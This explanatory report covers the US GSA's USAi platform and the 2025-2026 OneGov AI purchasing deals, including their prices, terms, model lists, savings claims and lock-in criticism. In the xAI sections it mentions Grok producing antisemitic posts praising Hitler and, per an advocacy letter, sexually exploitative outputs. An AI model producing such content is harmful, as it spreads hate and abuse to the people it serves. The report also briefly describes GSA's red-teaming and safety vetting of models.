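# USAi and the OneGov AI agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta

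## How USAi and OneGov relate, and whose models USAi carries

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from and runs technology services that they share. In August and September 2025 it reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta to supply AI products to federal agencies at little or no cost. The agreements are part of OneGov, a purchasing programme that GSA began that spring. In the same weeks GSA opened USAi, its own platform at USAi.gov, where federal employees can use and compare models from several companies. The two overlap in suppliers and purpose, but agencies join USAi and place OneGov orders separately, and can do one without the other.

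### From catalogue to deployment

Federal agencies often buy AI software through the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a set of contracts that GSA has negotiated in advance with approved vendors. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, describes the Schedule as a simplified way to buy commercial goods and services at volume prices. An agency places an order under an existing GSA contract instead of awarding its own, which saves a good deal of time. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award.

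Under OneGov, which GSA launched in April 2025, GSA negotiates one deal with the maker of a technology on behalf of the whole government, in place of many agency deals. Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* likened this to treating all government customers as a single large purchaser. It reported that a dozen companies had such deals by mid-August 2025, including Adobe, Salesforce, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. The AI offers were thus late additions to a programme that mostly covered ordinary business software.

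FedRAMP is the federal programme that authorises cloud services as secure enough for government data, at levels such as Low and High. GSA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Justification* describes its principle as "authorize once, reuse many times", meaning that one assessment of a cloud service serves every agency that wants to use it. Assessments used to take more than a year, but GSA says they have taken about five weeks since it introduced a faster track, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. AI chatbots got priority on that track, though in *AI in Action* (2025) GSA did not expect the first three of these authorisations, at the Low level, until January 2026. Agencies could order some of the products well before then, because GSA's buying rules accept a provider that is still going through authorisation.

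Even with FedRAMP authorisation, an agency can use a product only after an official grants an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the risk of running a particular system for a particular use. According to GAO's summary, guidance from the White House budget office calls for that decision before any AI system is deployed. GSA advises agencies to build on an ATO that another agency has already granted. The step can still take months, so an agency may hold a nearly free licence that its staff cannot yet use.

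### August 2025

On 5 August 2025 GSA announced that it had added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule, which made them available to order through GSA's marketplace. Within about a week, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to time-limited deals at a nominal price. USAi opened on 14 August, before Google, Meta and xAI made their AI offers.

GSA presented USAi as the place to try models before buying them. In GSA's launch release, Josh Gruenbaum, who headed the agency's purchasing arm, spoke of finding solutions "prior to making procurement decisions". But agencies could order from OpenAI and Anthropic days before they had a shared place to test either company's models.

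Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, later gave a reason for having both USAi and OneGov. In MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026), he described an "inertia problem" in which agencies do not want to buy every employee a licence just to find out whether a chatbot is worth having. OneGov addresses this by making the licence almost free, and USAi by letting staff try the models without a licence from each company and recording how staff use them.

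### How USAi works

The platform grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA gave its own employees in March 2025. Whitman told an industry audience a few days after the launch that copying GSA's infrastructure for other agencies "really isn't that big of a lift", according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025). Agencies paid nothing at first. The money came from the Federal Citizen Services Fund, a GSA account that receives appropriations from Congress and reimbursements from other agencies.

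Agencies joining USAi began with calls and demonstrations, then signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA. According to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, staff then set up a dedicated environment for each partner agency and produced the documentation and workflows required for an authorization to operate (ATO). Employees can reach the service only from an approved government network within a participating agency. On its AI overview page, *Super intelligence*, GSA rates USAi as "FISMA Moderate," the middle of three impact levels under the federal information security law. GSA's *USAi System Rules of Behavior* forbid classified national security information and leave personal and other sensitive data to each agency's policy.

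An agency with access to USAi has three tools. The chat works much like a commercial chatbot, except that the user can choose among several companies' models. GSA adds its own safety guardrails and standing instructions, including one not to recommend particular political views, companies or products.

The second tool is an application programming interface (API), through which an agency's own software sends requests to the models. GSA's *API Documentation* sets out a single request format, modelled on OpenAI's, so a developer can switch from Claude to Gemini largely by changing the model name in the request. Some functions, such as audio, are missing. Each access key is limited to three chat requests per second, and an agency can set a weekly spending limit per person.

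The API comes with fewer protections than the chat. Requests to OpenAI and xAI models pass through a content filter from Microsoft's Azure cloud. For Google, Anthropic and Meta models, GSA adds no protections beyond those the provider has built in, and the team that builds the application bears full responsibility for its security and safety. GSA also warns developers that an access key is not an authorisation to deploy. An agency that wants to put its own application into service therefore still needs an ATO, although USAi shortens the process of getting one.

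The third tool is a management console, which administrators use to control who may use which model, run GSA's tests or their own, and track topics, adoption and costs. Companies may charge a flat rate per user, or "seat", or charge by the token, the small piece of text in which they measure model use. Paying by the token costs less for light users, but above some volume a seat is cheaper. Whitman told FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) that agencies could use their own cost data to find that volume before committing to a contract.

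GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* makes each agency responsible for its own users' prompts, responses and uploaded files. Agency administrators can see the logs for a limited period before the system automatically deletes them, so an agency that needs them as federal records has to export them in time. USAi processes data only in FedRAMP-authorised clouds, and GSA states that the models' developers have no access to prompts, responses or documents.

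GSA planned USAi as a six-month trial that would end in February 2026, but it stayed free until September 2026, when GSA introduced a fee. Its purpose also changed. In August 2025, Whitman called USAi support for "the immediate term" and expected the market to take over. By December, he was describing it as something agencies could build into production systems, and in October 2026 his colleague Ryan Palmer spoke of a transition from small pilots to operational use.

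### The two routes side by side

GSA's *Buy SI*, the agency's buying page, shows both routes in a single table. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal bodies began to use for AI in autumn 2026.) The main differences, as of late November 2026, are these:

| | OneGov order | USAi |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency gets | One company's own product, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise | Models from several companies, behind GSA's chat, API and console |
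| Who runs the interface | The company | GSA |
| Where the agency applies | Usually a reseller | GSA, through USAi.gov |
| Who is eligible | All federal agencies; for OpenAI and Anthropic also state, local, territorial and tribal governments | All federal agencies |
| Basis of the price | A token sum per agency or a discount on usage, depending on the company | A platform fee plus usage costs |

An agency that has settled on one supplier will generally get more from the OneGov product, which includes whatever features the company builds around its model. USAi offers a wider range of models. Whitman told MeriTalk that many agencies have access to only one or two of the large cloud providers, which limits the models they can use. Small agencies may benefit most, and one told GSA that it could not have had these capabilities otherwise. Whitman also acknowledged that an agency using a shared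 service does not fully control it or freely choose its models, and that GSA may never prioritise a specialised need.

The suppliers on the two routes do not match exactly either. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a OneGov offer on the buying page but no model in the USAi documentation, while Meta has a model on USAi but no row of its own on the buying page. (US)AI, a Maryland firm with a similar name, is separate from USAi. It won a OneGov contract in October 2026, as Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*.

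How GSA obtains the models is only partly public. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) summarizes GAO's findings that GSA tested several AI products for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, and that the contracts included clear terms on data ownership. GSA has not publicly identified those contracts or the sellers. According to the technical documentation, OpenAI's and xAI's models run behind Azure's filter, which suggests that Microsoft's cloud hosts them. The documentation also mentions Google's model-hosting service, Vertex AI, and Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, without specifying which companies' models each one hosts. Presumably Gemini runs on Vertex AI, and Claude, Llama or both run on Bedrock.

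If so, GSA buys much of its model use from cloud providers rather than from the model companies. This helps explain how GSA can promise that those companies do not see agency prompts. For Gemini, however, Google would be both the model company and the cloud provider, so the promise would have to depend on the terms of the service.

It is also unclear whether OneGov prices apply to USAi. The discounts on GSA's buying page are for specific products, such as Claude Enterprise, and GSA has not published the rates it pays for the same companies' models on USAi. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, said the agency was still focused on passing OneGov savings on to USAi customers. This was a statement of intent, and he gave no figures. An agency comparing the two routes would need a quote for each.

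### The models on the platform

USAi opened with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Early demonstrations had shown that GSA was also considering xAI, Amazon, Cohere, Mistral AI, AI21 Labs and Stability AI. The absence of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, drew the most notice because the company had launched a government version the month before. GSA was reviewing Grok at the time.

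GSA decides which models agencies can choose from on USAi, a role one of its officials described as a "curator of sorts" in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. Before a model appears, testers check its safety, for instance whether it produces hate speech, then how well it answers questions, and finally how it holds up under red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it fail. GSA can also remove a model that does not meet its standards. Users rate the answers of admitted models, and GSA analyses the ratings to rank the suppliers and see which models suit which kinds of question.

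The same official added that American-made models were the primary focus, which may explain which of the six candidates got in. The two American firms, Amazon and xAI, both did. The other four, Mistral AI (French), AI21 Labs (Israeli), Stability AI (British) and Cohere (Canadian), have no chat models in the current documentation. Cohere does have an embedding model there, which turns text into numbers so that software can search documents by meaning. GSA has not given nationality as the reason for any particular exclusion.

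Three months after its launch, USAi had added models from Amazon and Microsoft, according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like 'code development' between agencies*. It still lacked Grok, although xAI had already signed its OneGov agreement, which GSA said completed its set of frontier models. xAI was on the platform by April 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026).

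The latest available list is in the API documentation. It is undated, but its use of "SI" places it in autumn 2026 or later. It names 27 models:

- **Anthropic:** ten Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5. GSA had suspended the company's models for part of 2026.
- **OpenAI:** ten models, from GPT 5.2 to GPT 6.1 Sol.
- **Google:** Gemini 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8, all in the Flash version.
- **xAI:** Grok 4, 4.3 and 4.6.
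- **Meta:** Llama 4 Maverick.

Amazon and Microsoft have no chat models on this list. A given employee may see a different selection, because availability varies between agency environments. The list has also changed quickly. An earlier version of the same documentation listed Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 3.2 and Gemini, and none of those Claude or Llama models remains.

Published figures on USAi adoption count agencies in different ways. GSA was "actively partnering" with more than 15 agencies three months after the launch, and in December 2025 FedTech reported that it had rolled USAi out to more than 20. GSA's budget request, published in April 2026, put the number of agencies using it at 15, with others on a waiting list. Partnering, rolling out and using are different things, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that agencies had left. In June 2026 GSA's deputy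 administrator, Michael Lynch, gave a figure of more than 25 agencies and a plan to add 60 by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026). GSA has not published how many employees use the platform or how much they use it, though Whitman has described a wide gap between heavy and light users.

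## What each of the five 2025 agreements offered

GSA announced the five agreements over seven weeks, beginning with OpenAI on 6 August 2025 and ending with xAI on 25 September. Its releases give these terms:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2025 | 6 August | 12 August | 21 August | 22 September | 25 September |
| Product | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | Gemini for Government | Llama models | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast |
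| Price | $1 | $1 | $0.47 | Free | $0.42 |
| Unit of price | Agency | Agency | Agency | None | Agency or "organization" |
| Original term | One year | Up to one year | "Through 2026" | None stated | 18 months, to March 2027 |
| Who may order | Federal agencies | Civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts | Federal agencies | Federal agencies, with no order needed | Federal agencies |
| Extras | 60 days of unlimited advanced models; training | Technical support | AI agents, NotebookLM, image and video tools, security features | GSA's check against federal requirements | Dedicated engineers; training |

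Each of the four paid offers has a single price for a whole organisation, whatever its size. The releases do not define "agency", although a federal department usually contains many agencies and bureaus. GSA's *OneGov IT*, the online catalogue of OneGov discounts, defines the unit only for Grok, where 42 cents covers access for every employee of a "participating department, agency, or bureau".

GSA negotiated with the AI companies, but agencies ordered most of these products from resellers, which sell other companies' software under their own Schedule contracts. The catalogue describes this as an "intentional transition period" while GSA sets up direct contracts.

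### OpenAI

ChatGPT Enterprise is the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to large organisations. According to its release, GSA offered it to every participating federal agency for $1 for one year through the Multiple Award Schedule. Gruenbaum urged other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead", and Anthropic matched the price six days later.

The agreement also gave agencies unlimited use of "advanced models" for "an additional 60 day period". The release does not name those models or say when the 60 days begin, so the period could fall within the year or follow it. The offer suggests that the ordinary subscription limited employees' use of the most capable models. If so, an agency that judged ChatGPT by those 60 days would have been judging a less restricted service than the $1 subscription normally provided.

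The training consisted of introductory materials for government employees and an online community where they could share their experiences. Agencies could also get custom training and guided sessions from OpenAI or its partners. By August 2026, GSA's catalogue listed the offer as ending on 30 September. In September, GSA announced a new agreement, priced by usage, that it expected to take effect on 1 October.

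### Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement covered Claude for Enterprise, its commercial version for large organisations, and Claude for Government, which has FedRAMP High authorisation and can handle sensitive unclassified work. Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a purchase guide from the reseller that sold the offer, gives law enforcement records and financial or legal data as examples. Claude for Enterprise could search the web and connect to software such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Anthropic also promised technical support to help agencies adopt Claude quickly.

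The guide sets two limits that are easy to miss in GSA's announcement. GSA promised Anthropic's "frontier models with continuous updates", but the guide restricts buyers to the "Haiku and Sonnet base models only". These were the small and medium sizes of Claude, so the $1 price did not cover the largest, Opus. Under the guide, both the offer and the access were due to end on 10 August 2026, which is why GSA wrote "up to a full year". An agency that ordered in February would have had about six months. Anthropic later postponed the end date.

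OpenAI's offer was for the executive branch only, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*. Anthropic's offer also extended to Congress and the courts, subject to their own approval. Within the executive branch, Anthropic's offer was for civilian agencies, which excludes the Defense Department. GSA told executive agencies to order through the Schedule, and legislative and judicial offices to use their own "designated contract vehicles" on the same terms. But Carahsoft's guide describes the $1 deal as available only on Carahsoft's Schedule contract, and does not explain how the other two branches would get it.

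GSA removed Anthropic from the Schedule and USAi on 27 February 2026, then restored it after a court injunction, according to GSA (2026).

### The unit of Claude's price

GSA's 2025 release gives the price of Claude as "Access for $1 Per Agency", but three news reports from 2026 give it as $1 per user: *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026), *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). An agency with 10,000 users would pay $1 at the per-agency price and $10,000 at the per-user price.

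The new wording probably came from GSA's catalogue. Will's report cites an update to the catalogue, and a copy from late August 2026 already listed Claude at "$1 per User". Earlier that month, FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) still described the AI offers as priced per agency.

Carahsoft, the reseller, consistently gives the price per organisation in its own documents. *OneGov Initiative*, its web page for the offer, lists both Claude products as "Priced per organization". Carahsoft revised its purchase guide in mid-2026 to show a later end date, 30 September, but kept the phrase "Price per organization".

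Carahsoft's wording is the better evidence, because agencies ordered under its contract. The price most likely stayed at $1 per organisation, and "per user" was a mistake in the catalogue that reporters repeated. The unit may instead have changed late in the offer without Carahsoft updating its guide. None of these documents mentions a change, and only the contract could settle the question.

### Google

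Gemini for Government is a suite of AI and cloud services. It includes image and video generation, enterprise search of an organisation's own files, and NotebookLM, a tool for working with a chosen set of documents (GSA, 2025). Employees can use ready-made AI agents for multi-step tasks such as researching a topic, or build their own. The package also includes security features such as access management and threat protection. GSA's announcement says that Google Cloud Platform products have FedRAMP High authorisation, but does not say so separately for each AI tool in the suite.

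The Gemini offer followed an April 2025 agreement on Google Workspace, the company's email, document and meeting software. MeriTalk reported that the earlier deal took 71 percent off the Schedule price for orders of any size until 30 September 2025. The Gemini offer instead charged each agency a flat 47 cents. Google's announcement, *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025), presented the suite as building on the Workspace discount. GSA's release does not list Workspace as a requirement for buying Gemini.

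Google's discounts extended beyond its AI suite. By August 2026 GSA's catalogue listed Gemini together with 20 percent off Google's own cloud services and 50 percent off standard charges for moving data out of its cloud. It listed Workspace separately at 67 percent off. An agency that bought Gemini for 47 cents might therefore also spend more on Google's other products, which did not have nominal prices.

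The original term is less clear than the price. GSA's release describes the offer as "valid through 2026", but the catalogue later gave each agency 12 months and set an end date of 30 September 2026. Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* gives the same date as the last day to buy. Federal fiscal year 2026 ended that day, so GSA may have meant the fiscal year. If the date was only a deadline for orders, an agency that bought late would still have had its full 12 months, unlike a late buyer of Claude. Google has since extended the offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

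### xAI

In its announcement, GSA described the Grok offer as having the lowest price and longest duration to date. Each organisation would pay 42 cents for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. xAI would provide introductory training and assign engineers to help agencies use the models.

Agencies using Grok could upgrade to enterprise subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP and with the Defense Department's own security levels for cloud services, which would also have more features and higher usage limits. The basic offer probably lacked the same security standing, so an agency that wanted to use Grok for sensitive work might have had to pay for the upgrade.

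The Grok offer's 18-month term ends on 14 March 2027, according to GSA's catalogue. MeriTalk understood March 2027 as the deadline for agencies to join. GSA's release does not specify whether an agency that joins late gets a full 18 months. On 25 November 2026, GSA still listed Grok at 42 cents until March 2027, making it the only one of the four paid offers still in its original term.

### Grok's delayed entry

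xAI could have had an agreement weeks earlier. In July 2025 Grok produced a series of antisemitic posts, some of them praising Hitler. Within days, on 14 July, xAI announced a government division, a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and a place on the GSA Schedule, according to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*.

In August, FedScoop compared Carahsoft's website with an archived version and found that the reseller no longer listed xAI among its federal offerings through GSA, though it still listed an xAI offer for state and local governments. A public code repository that mentioned GSA's work with Grok had also gone offline in July, after FedScoop asked the agency about the chatbot.

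Wired magazine reported that month that GSA had planned an xAI partnership like the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The report drew on emails between GSA and several AI developers, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract*. One GSA employee told Wired that the agency's leaders were still asking about progress on Grok the week after the antisemitic posts. Shortly before the planned announcement, staff were told to remove Grok from the contract offering. Futurism, which retold the report, noted that the official reason was unclear, though two employees blamed the posts. That explanation comes from unnamed employees, but it is consistent with the timing and the missing listing.

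GSA has given little public explanation of why it went ahead in September. Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI’s Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, a brief news summary, attributes the approval to a review of Grok 3 and Grok 4 by GSA's AI safety team, which found Grok 4 acceptable under the agency's guidelines. GSA's release mentions neither the review nor the July posts.

### Objections to the Grok agreement

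Advocacy groups had tried to stop federal use of Grok before GSA signed. On 28 August 2025, a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to Axios (2025), the coalition included more than 30 groups, most of which opposed many of President Trump's policies. They still based their case on his executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* argued that Grok's "ideological bias, erratic behavior, and tolerance for hate speech" made it incompatible with that order. The groups also objected to a lack of safety testing.

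After the agreement, Public Citizen said in a statement that Common Dreams published that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had testified several times at a Senate hearing that Grok violated the order. If the group's account of his testimony is accurate, GSA made Grok available to every agency despite the stated view of a senior White House official. The coalition wrote to Vought again on 29 October, in Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), and FedScoop reported that this letter also cited Kratsios.

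In a third letter, dated 2 February 2026, Public Citizen (2026) called for agencies to decommission Grok and added "sexually exploitative outputs" to the earlier complaints. It also quoted Elon Musk's description of the chatbot as "very dumb". The group said it had received no reply to the August or October letter, according to Decrypt. GSA kept Grok available on the original terms.

### Meta

GSA announced its arrangement with Meta three days before the Grok agreement. It involved no purchase, because Meta already publishes the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers set during training and used to run the model. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights for free and run the model on their own computers. Meta had already made Llama available to government agencies and contractors for national security work.

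GSA therefore had no subscription price to negotiate. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) contrasts the arrangement with "traditional OneGov agreements" and says it needed no procurement negotiations. The announcements give no end date, and Llama was not among the 23 discounts in GSA's catalogue in August 2026.

GSA contributed what it called "backend work" to verify that Llama meets federal requirements and that agencies have consistent access to it (GSA, 2025). GSA mentioned legal requirements but did not list them. Since Meta sets conditions on the use of Llama, GSA presumably examined whether a federal agency could accept the licence. Agencies do not have to repeat the work GSA did centrally, though each still needs its own ATO.

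Llama is free, but agencies must pay to run it. FedScoop reported that employees would be able to use it "at no cost for the agency", and Meta's summary likewise says that agencies can build and deploy applications for free. Later in the summary, Meta refers only to "a lower cost", GSA's phrase, which is more accurate. An agency must buy or rent powerful computers and needs engineers to install the model, connect it to other software and keep it secure. With the four paid offers, the company runs the service, and the nominal price covers access to it.

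For a small agency that only wants a chatbot, a finished product at 47 cents would probably cost far less than running a free Llama model. Llama makes more sense for an agency that has its own engineers and wants to keep its data on systems it controls. That agency also depends less on Meta, which cannot raise the price of a copy already running on the agency's computers. Agencies that can't run Llama themselves can use it through USAi.

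## How the prices were set, and what replaced them

All four nominal prices were "limited-time offers" to agencies. GSA negotiated with the company that makes the product to get a temporary discount on a Schedule contract, usually a reseller's. By August 2026 GSA had a standard procedure in which the company reads GSA's guide, checks that it qualifies, fills in a spreadsheet of products and submits its promotional offer. Agencies must still follow the ordinary ordering rules, including getting quotes and documenting their choice. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* (2026), a reseller executive said that the publicity had made a simple transaction look complicated, and that OneGov was still "like any other line item" on the Schedule.

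### Why the prices were so low

Competition for a foothold in government explains the OneGov AI prices better than GSA's own account does. GSA announced OpenAI's $1 offer with a public invitation to rivals, and Anthropic matched it. Google and xAI then went lower, and Perplexity later went down to 25 cents. GSA says it assesses OneGov prices using spending data, market research and past prices, so that they reflect "real market conditions", but that kind of analysis seems unlikely to produce a price of 47 cents for a whole agency.

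A few cents' difference in price did not matter to an agency's budget, but it gave each company something to announce. In Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026), Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said he thought the agreements had served "primarily as a way to focus attention" on products that GSA wanted agencies to consider.

GSA gave the Washington Examiner an example of the discount (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). ChatGPT Enterprise was already on the Schedule at $191 per user per year. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, and one with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000. Under the offer, either agency would have paid $1 in total.

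### What the savings figure assumes

In September 2026 GSA put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion. It said about $1.4 billion of this came from AI agreements, which it said had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. GSA did not explain how it had calculated either savings figure. Potomac Officers Club's *OneGov Has Surpassed $1.4B in AI Savings* (2026) reports that Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, attributed the $1.4 billion to discounts on AI tools. That suggests GSA compared what agencies paid with some list price.

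The $1.4 billion in savings that GSA claims comes to $400 for each of 3.5 million employees, more than twice the $191 annual price in the example. At $191 each, a year's access for all of them would cost about $669 million. Reaching $1.4 billion at that price would take about 25 months, but OpenAI's $1 offer lasted less than 14.

GSA may have used higher list prices. A figure of $400 a year is about $33 a month, within the $20 to $35 that a rival company gave as the usual commercial price. GSA may also have counted the same person once for each product, or included other AI offers, such as Microsoft's free first year of Copilot. The federal government has fewer than three million civilian employees, so the headcount of 3.5 million must include military personnel or some double counting.

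At its Schedule price, ChatGPT can account for only a small part of the total. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) puts the number of government employees with access at more than one million, and FedScoop reported that OpenAI's count included state and local users. A million licences at $191 would cost $191 million a year.

A larger problem is that the calculation seems to treat every licence as one that an agency would otherwise have bought. If an agency with 1,000 employees would have paid for only 200 licences, it saved $38,200, and the other 800 employees got licences it would not have bought at full price. Whitman himself has said that agencies were reluctant to buy everyone a licence. If he is right, much of the $1.4 billion is the list value of extra access rather than money agencies would have spent.

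Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, told FedScoop that a deal is good only "if you get something you need for less than you were willing to pay". GSA has not published what agencies were willing to pay.

### The case for the offers

Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. At $1, an agency can give the tool to every employee and see who uses it, instead of guessing in advance which 200 need a licence. Smeltzer said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, making the technology available to about 3.4 million people.

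Stanton also argued that the government's bargaining position is weaker when agencies negotiate separately and end up with different terms. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, made a similar point about a OneGov cloud deal, asking whether anyone would prefer 50 agencies negotiating for similar services to one negotiating for all of them.

Supporters can also point to competition. Several companies made comparable offers within weeks, so an agency could try more than one for a few dollars. Lawrence Hale, a GSA official who oversees technology purchasing, told FedScoop that GSA had deliberately made the early deals temporary to lower the barrier to entry. He said the agency would look at demand, performance and market conditions before deciding what came next.

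### Dependence on a product

Critics accept that the first year was cheap but worry about later years. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, said the companies wanted him to build "infrastructure and workflows" around their products, which would take too much time and effort to remove by the time the price rose. A government AI leader whom FedScoop did not name objected that the companies were not paying to connect their products to agency systems. Murphy replied that agencies would have had to pay for that even if they had bought licences at full price.

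Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, made the argument most fully in a March 2026 paper. FedScoop reported her view that the deals may not create traditional technical lock-in, in which an organisation's systems work with only one product. She is more concerned that employees get used to one chatbot and build up projects, instructions and routines in it, so that switching involves "unwinding months of institutional dependency".

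Tillipman also pointed to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, which warn against "buying-in". This means offering a price below cost in the hope of recovering the loss through later increases or follow-on contracts. She advised settling later prices and exit terms while agencies could still walk away easily, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal".

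ProPublica found a precedent in its reporting on Microsoft. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. Once agencies had installed it, switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and expensive, so they had little choice but to pay the higher subscription fees when the trial ended. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan had succeeded "beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft said its "sole goal" had been to answer an urgent government request to improve security.

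The comparison supports the critics, though the two cases differ. Microsoft was adding security features to systems that agencies already relied on, and replacing those systems is a large technical project. An employee who uses a chatbot mostly for questions and drafts can switch to another in an afternoon. The risk of lock-in is much greater for an agency that has built automated processes around one company's agents.

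GSA has publicly denied that OneGov creates lock-in, saying that agencies remain free to choose products and that companies still compete for each order. That addresses the complaint about restricted choice, but not Tillipman's point that a free choice can become expensive to reverse. GSA officials have shown some concern about this themselves. In September 2025, according to MeriTalk, they said they were trying to lengthen short deals so that agencies would not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure". OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is GSA's term for the maker of a product.

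### Smaller rivals

Ask Sage, a smaller AI platform company, challenged the offers almost immediately, filing protests on 15 August 2025 with GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts. Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the Air Force's chief software officer. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reported that he thought the agreements broke rules on security, pricing and competition. The company later extended its challenge to Google's offer.

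According to *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025), Ask Sage contrasted the $1 price with commercial prices of $20 to $35 per user per month and said that GSA could not show the $1 price was reasonable. It also objected that agencies would choose a product on its first-year price without knowing what later years would cost, which could weaken later competition.

The competition argument is the stronger of these. Rules on reasonable prices mainly protect the government from overpaying, which was not the danger here. But a small company that depends on subscriptions cannot match a competitor with billions in funding that gives its product away for a year. GSA lists reduced competition and disruption to small businesses among the common concerns about OneGov, and says it is addressing them by phasing the programme in. GAO's decision was due by 24 November 2025, and the offers stayed on sale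 after that date.

### What happened when the offers expired

In August 2026, with three of the four offers due to end on 30 September, agencies had little public information about what would follow. FedScoop found that, according to the reseller Carahsoft's Gemini page, customers had to renew at a per-user price. Carahsoft's ChatGPT page also described tiered prices based on the number of users. By the end of November, neither Google nor OpenAI had moved its OneGov offer to a per-user price.

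| | End of the nominal price | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | 50% off token use, to 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 31 October 2026, after extensions | 40% off token use, to January 2029 |
| Google | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Nothing announced |
| xAI | 14 March 2027 | Nothing announced |

OpenAI's agreement came first, on 10 September. It runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026 and uses consumption-based pricing, so agencies pay for the tokens they use. OpenAI waives its standard licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the charge for usage, with no minimum order. The offer is also open to state, local and tribal governments. It covers ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API, according to OpenAI Academy's *OpenAI OneGov 2.0* (2026). Each agency places and funds its own order. The discount applies to "eligible first-party usage"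 (OpenAI, *A new offer for US government organizations*), so it may not cover agencies that reach the models through another company's service.

For heavy users, the waived fee is the smaller part of the offer. In 2025, a year's subscription cost $191 at the Schedule price. The standard fee of $15 a month, or $180 a year, now covers only access, and usage is charged separately.

GSA attached some protections that address part of the criticism of the first deals. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post on the documents, reports that GSA's catalogue lists "most-favored pricing protections", a requirement that OpenAI give GSA data on use and savings, and a checkpoint after one year. Most-favoured pricing generally means a seller must match a better price it gives a comparable customer. The agreement also includes GSA's standard AI terms.

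GSA described the result as "stable, discounted pricing", but only the discount is clearly stable. The half-price rate would rise with the list price, and neither GSA's release nor OpenAI's announcement promises to hold list prices steady. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected companies to bring figures for usage, computing cost and overhead to renewal talks, but a percentage discount doesn't reveal any of those figures.

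Anthropic took longer. It had already moved the end date of its $1 offer from August to 30 September, and in mid-September it added another month, as Will reported. On 27 October GSA announced a 40 percent discount on tokens, again with no minimum purchase. The discount applies across Claude models, according to Wilkinson, while the $1 offer covered only Haiku and Sonnet. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) adds that the discount covers Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, and that state, local, tribal and territorial governments can also use it.

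Anthropic estimates that the discounts will save the government $1 billion. If that means savings against list prices, the estimate implies that governments will spend $1.5 billion on usage that would cost $2.5 billion at full price. Anthropic reported that weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February, and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year.

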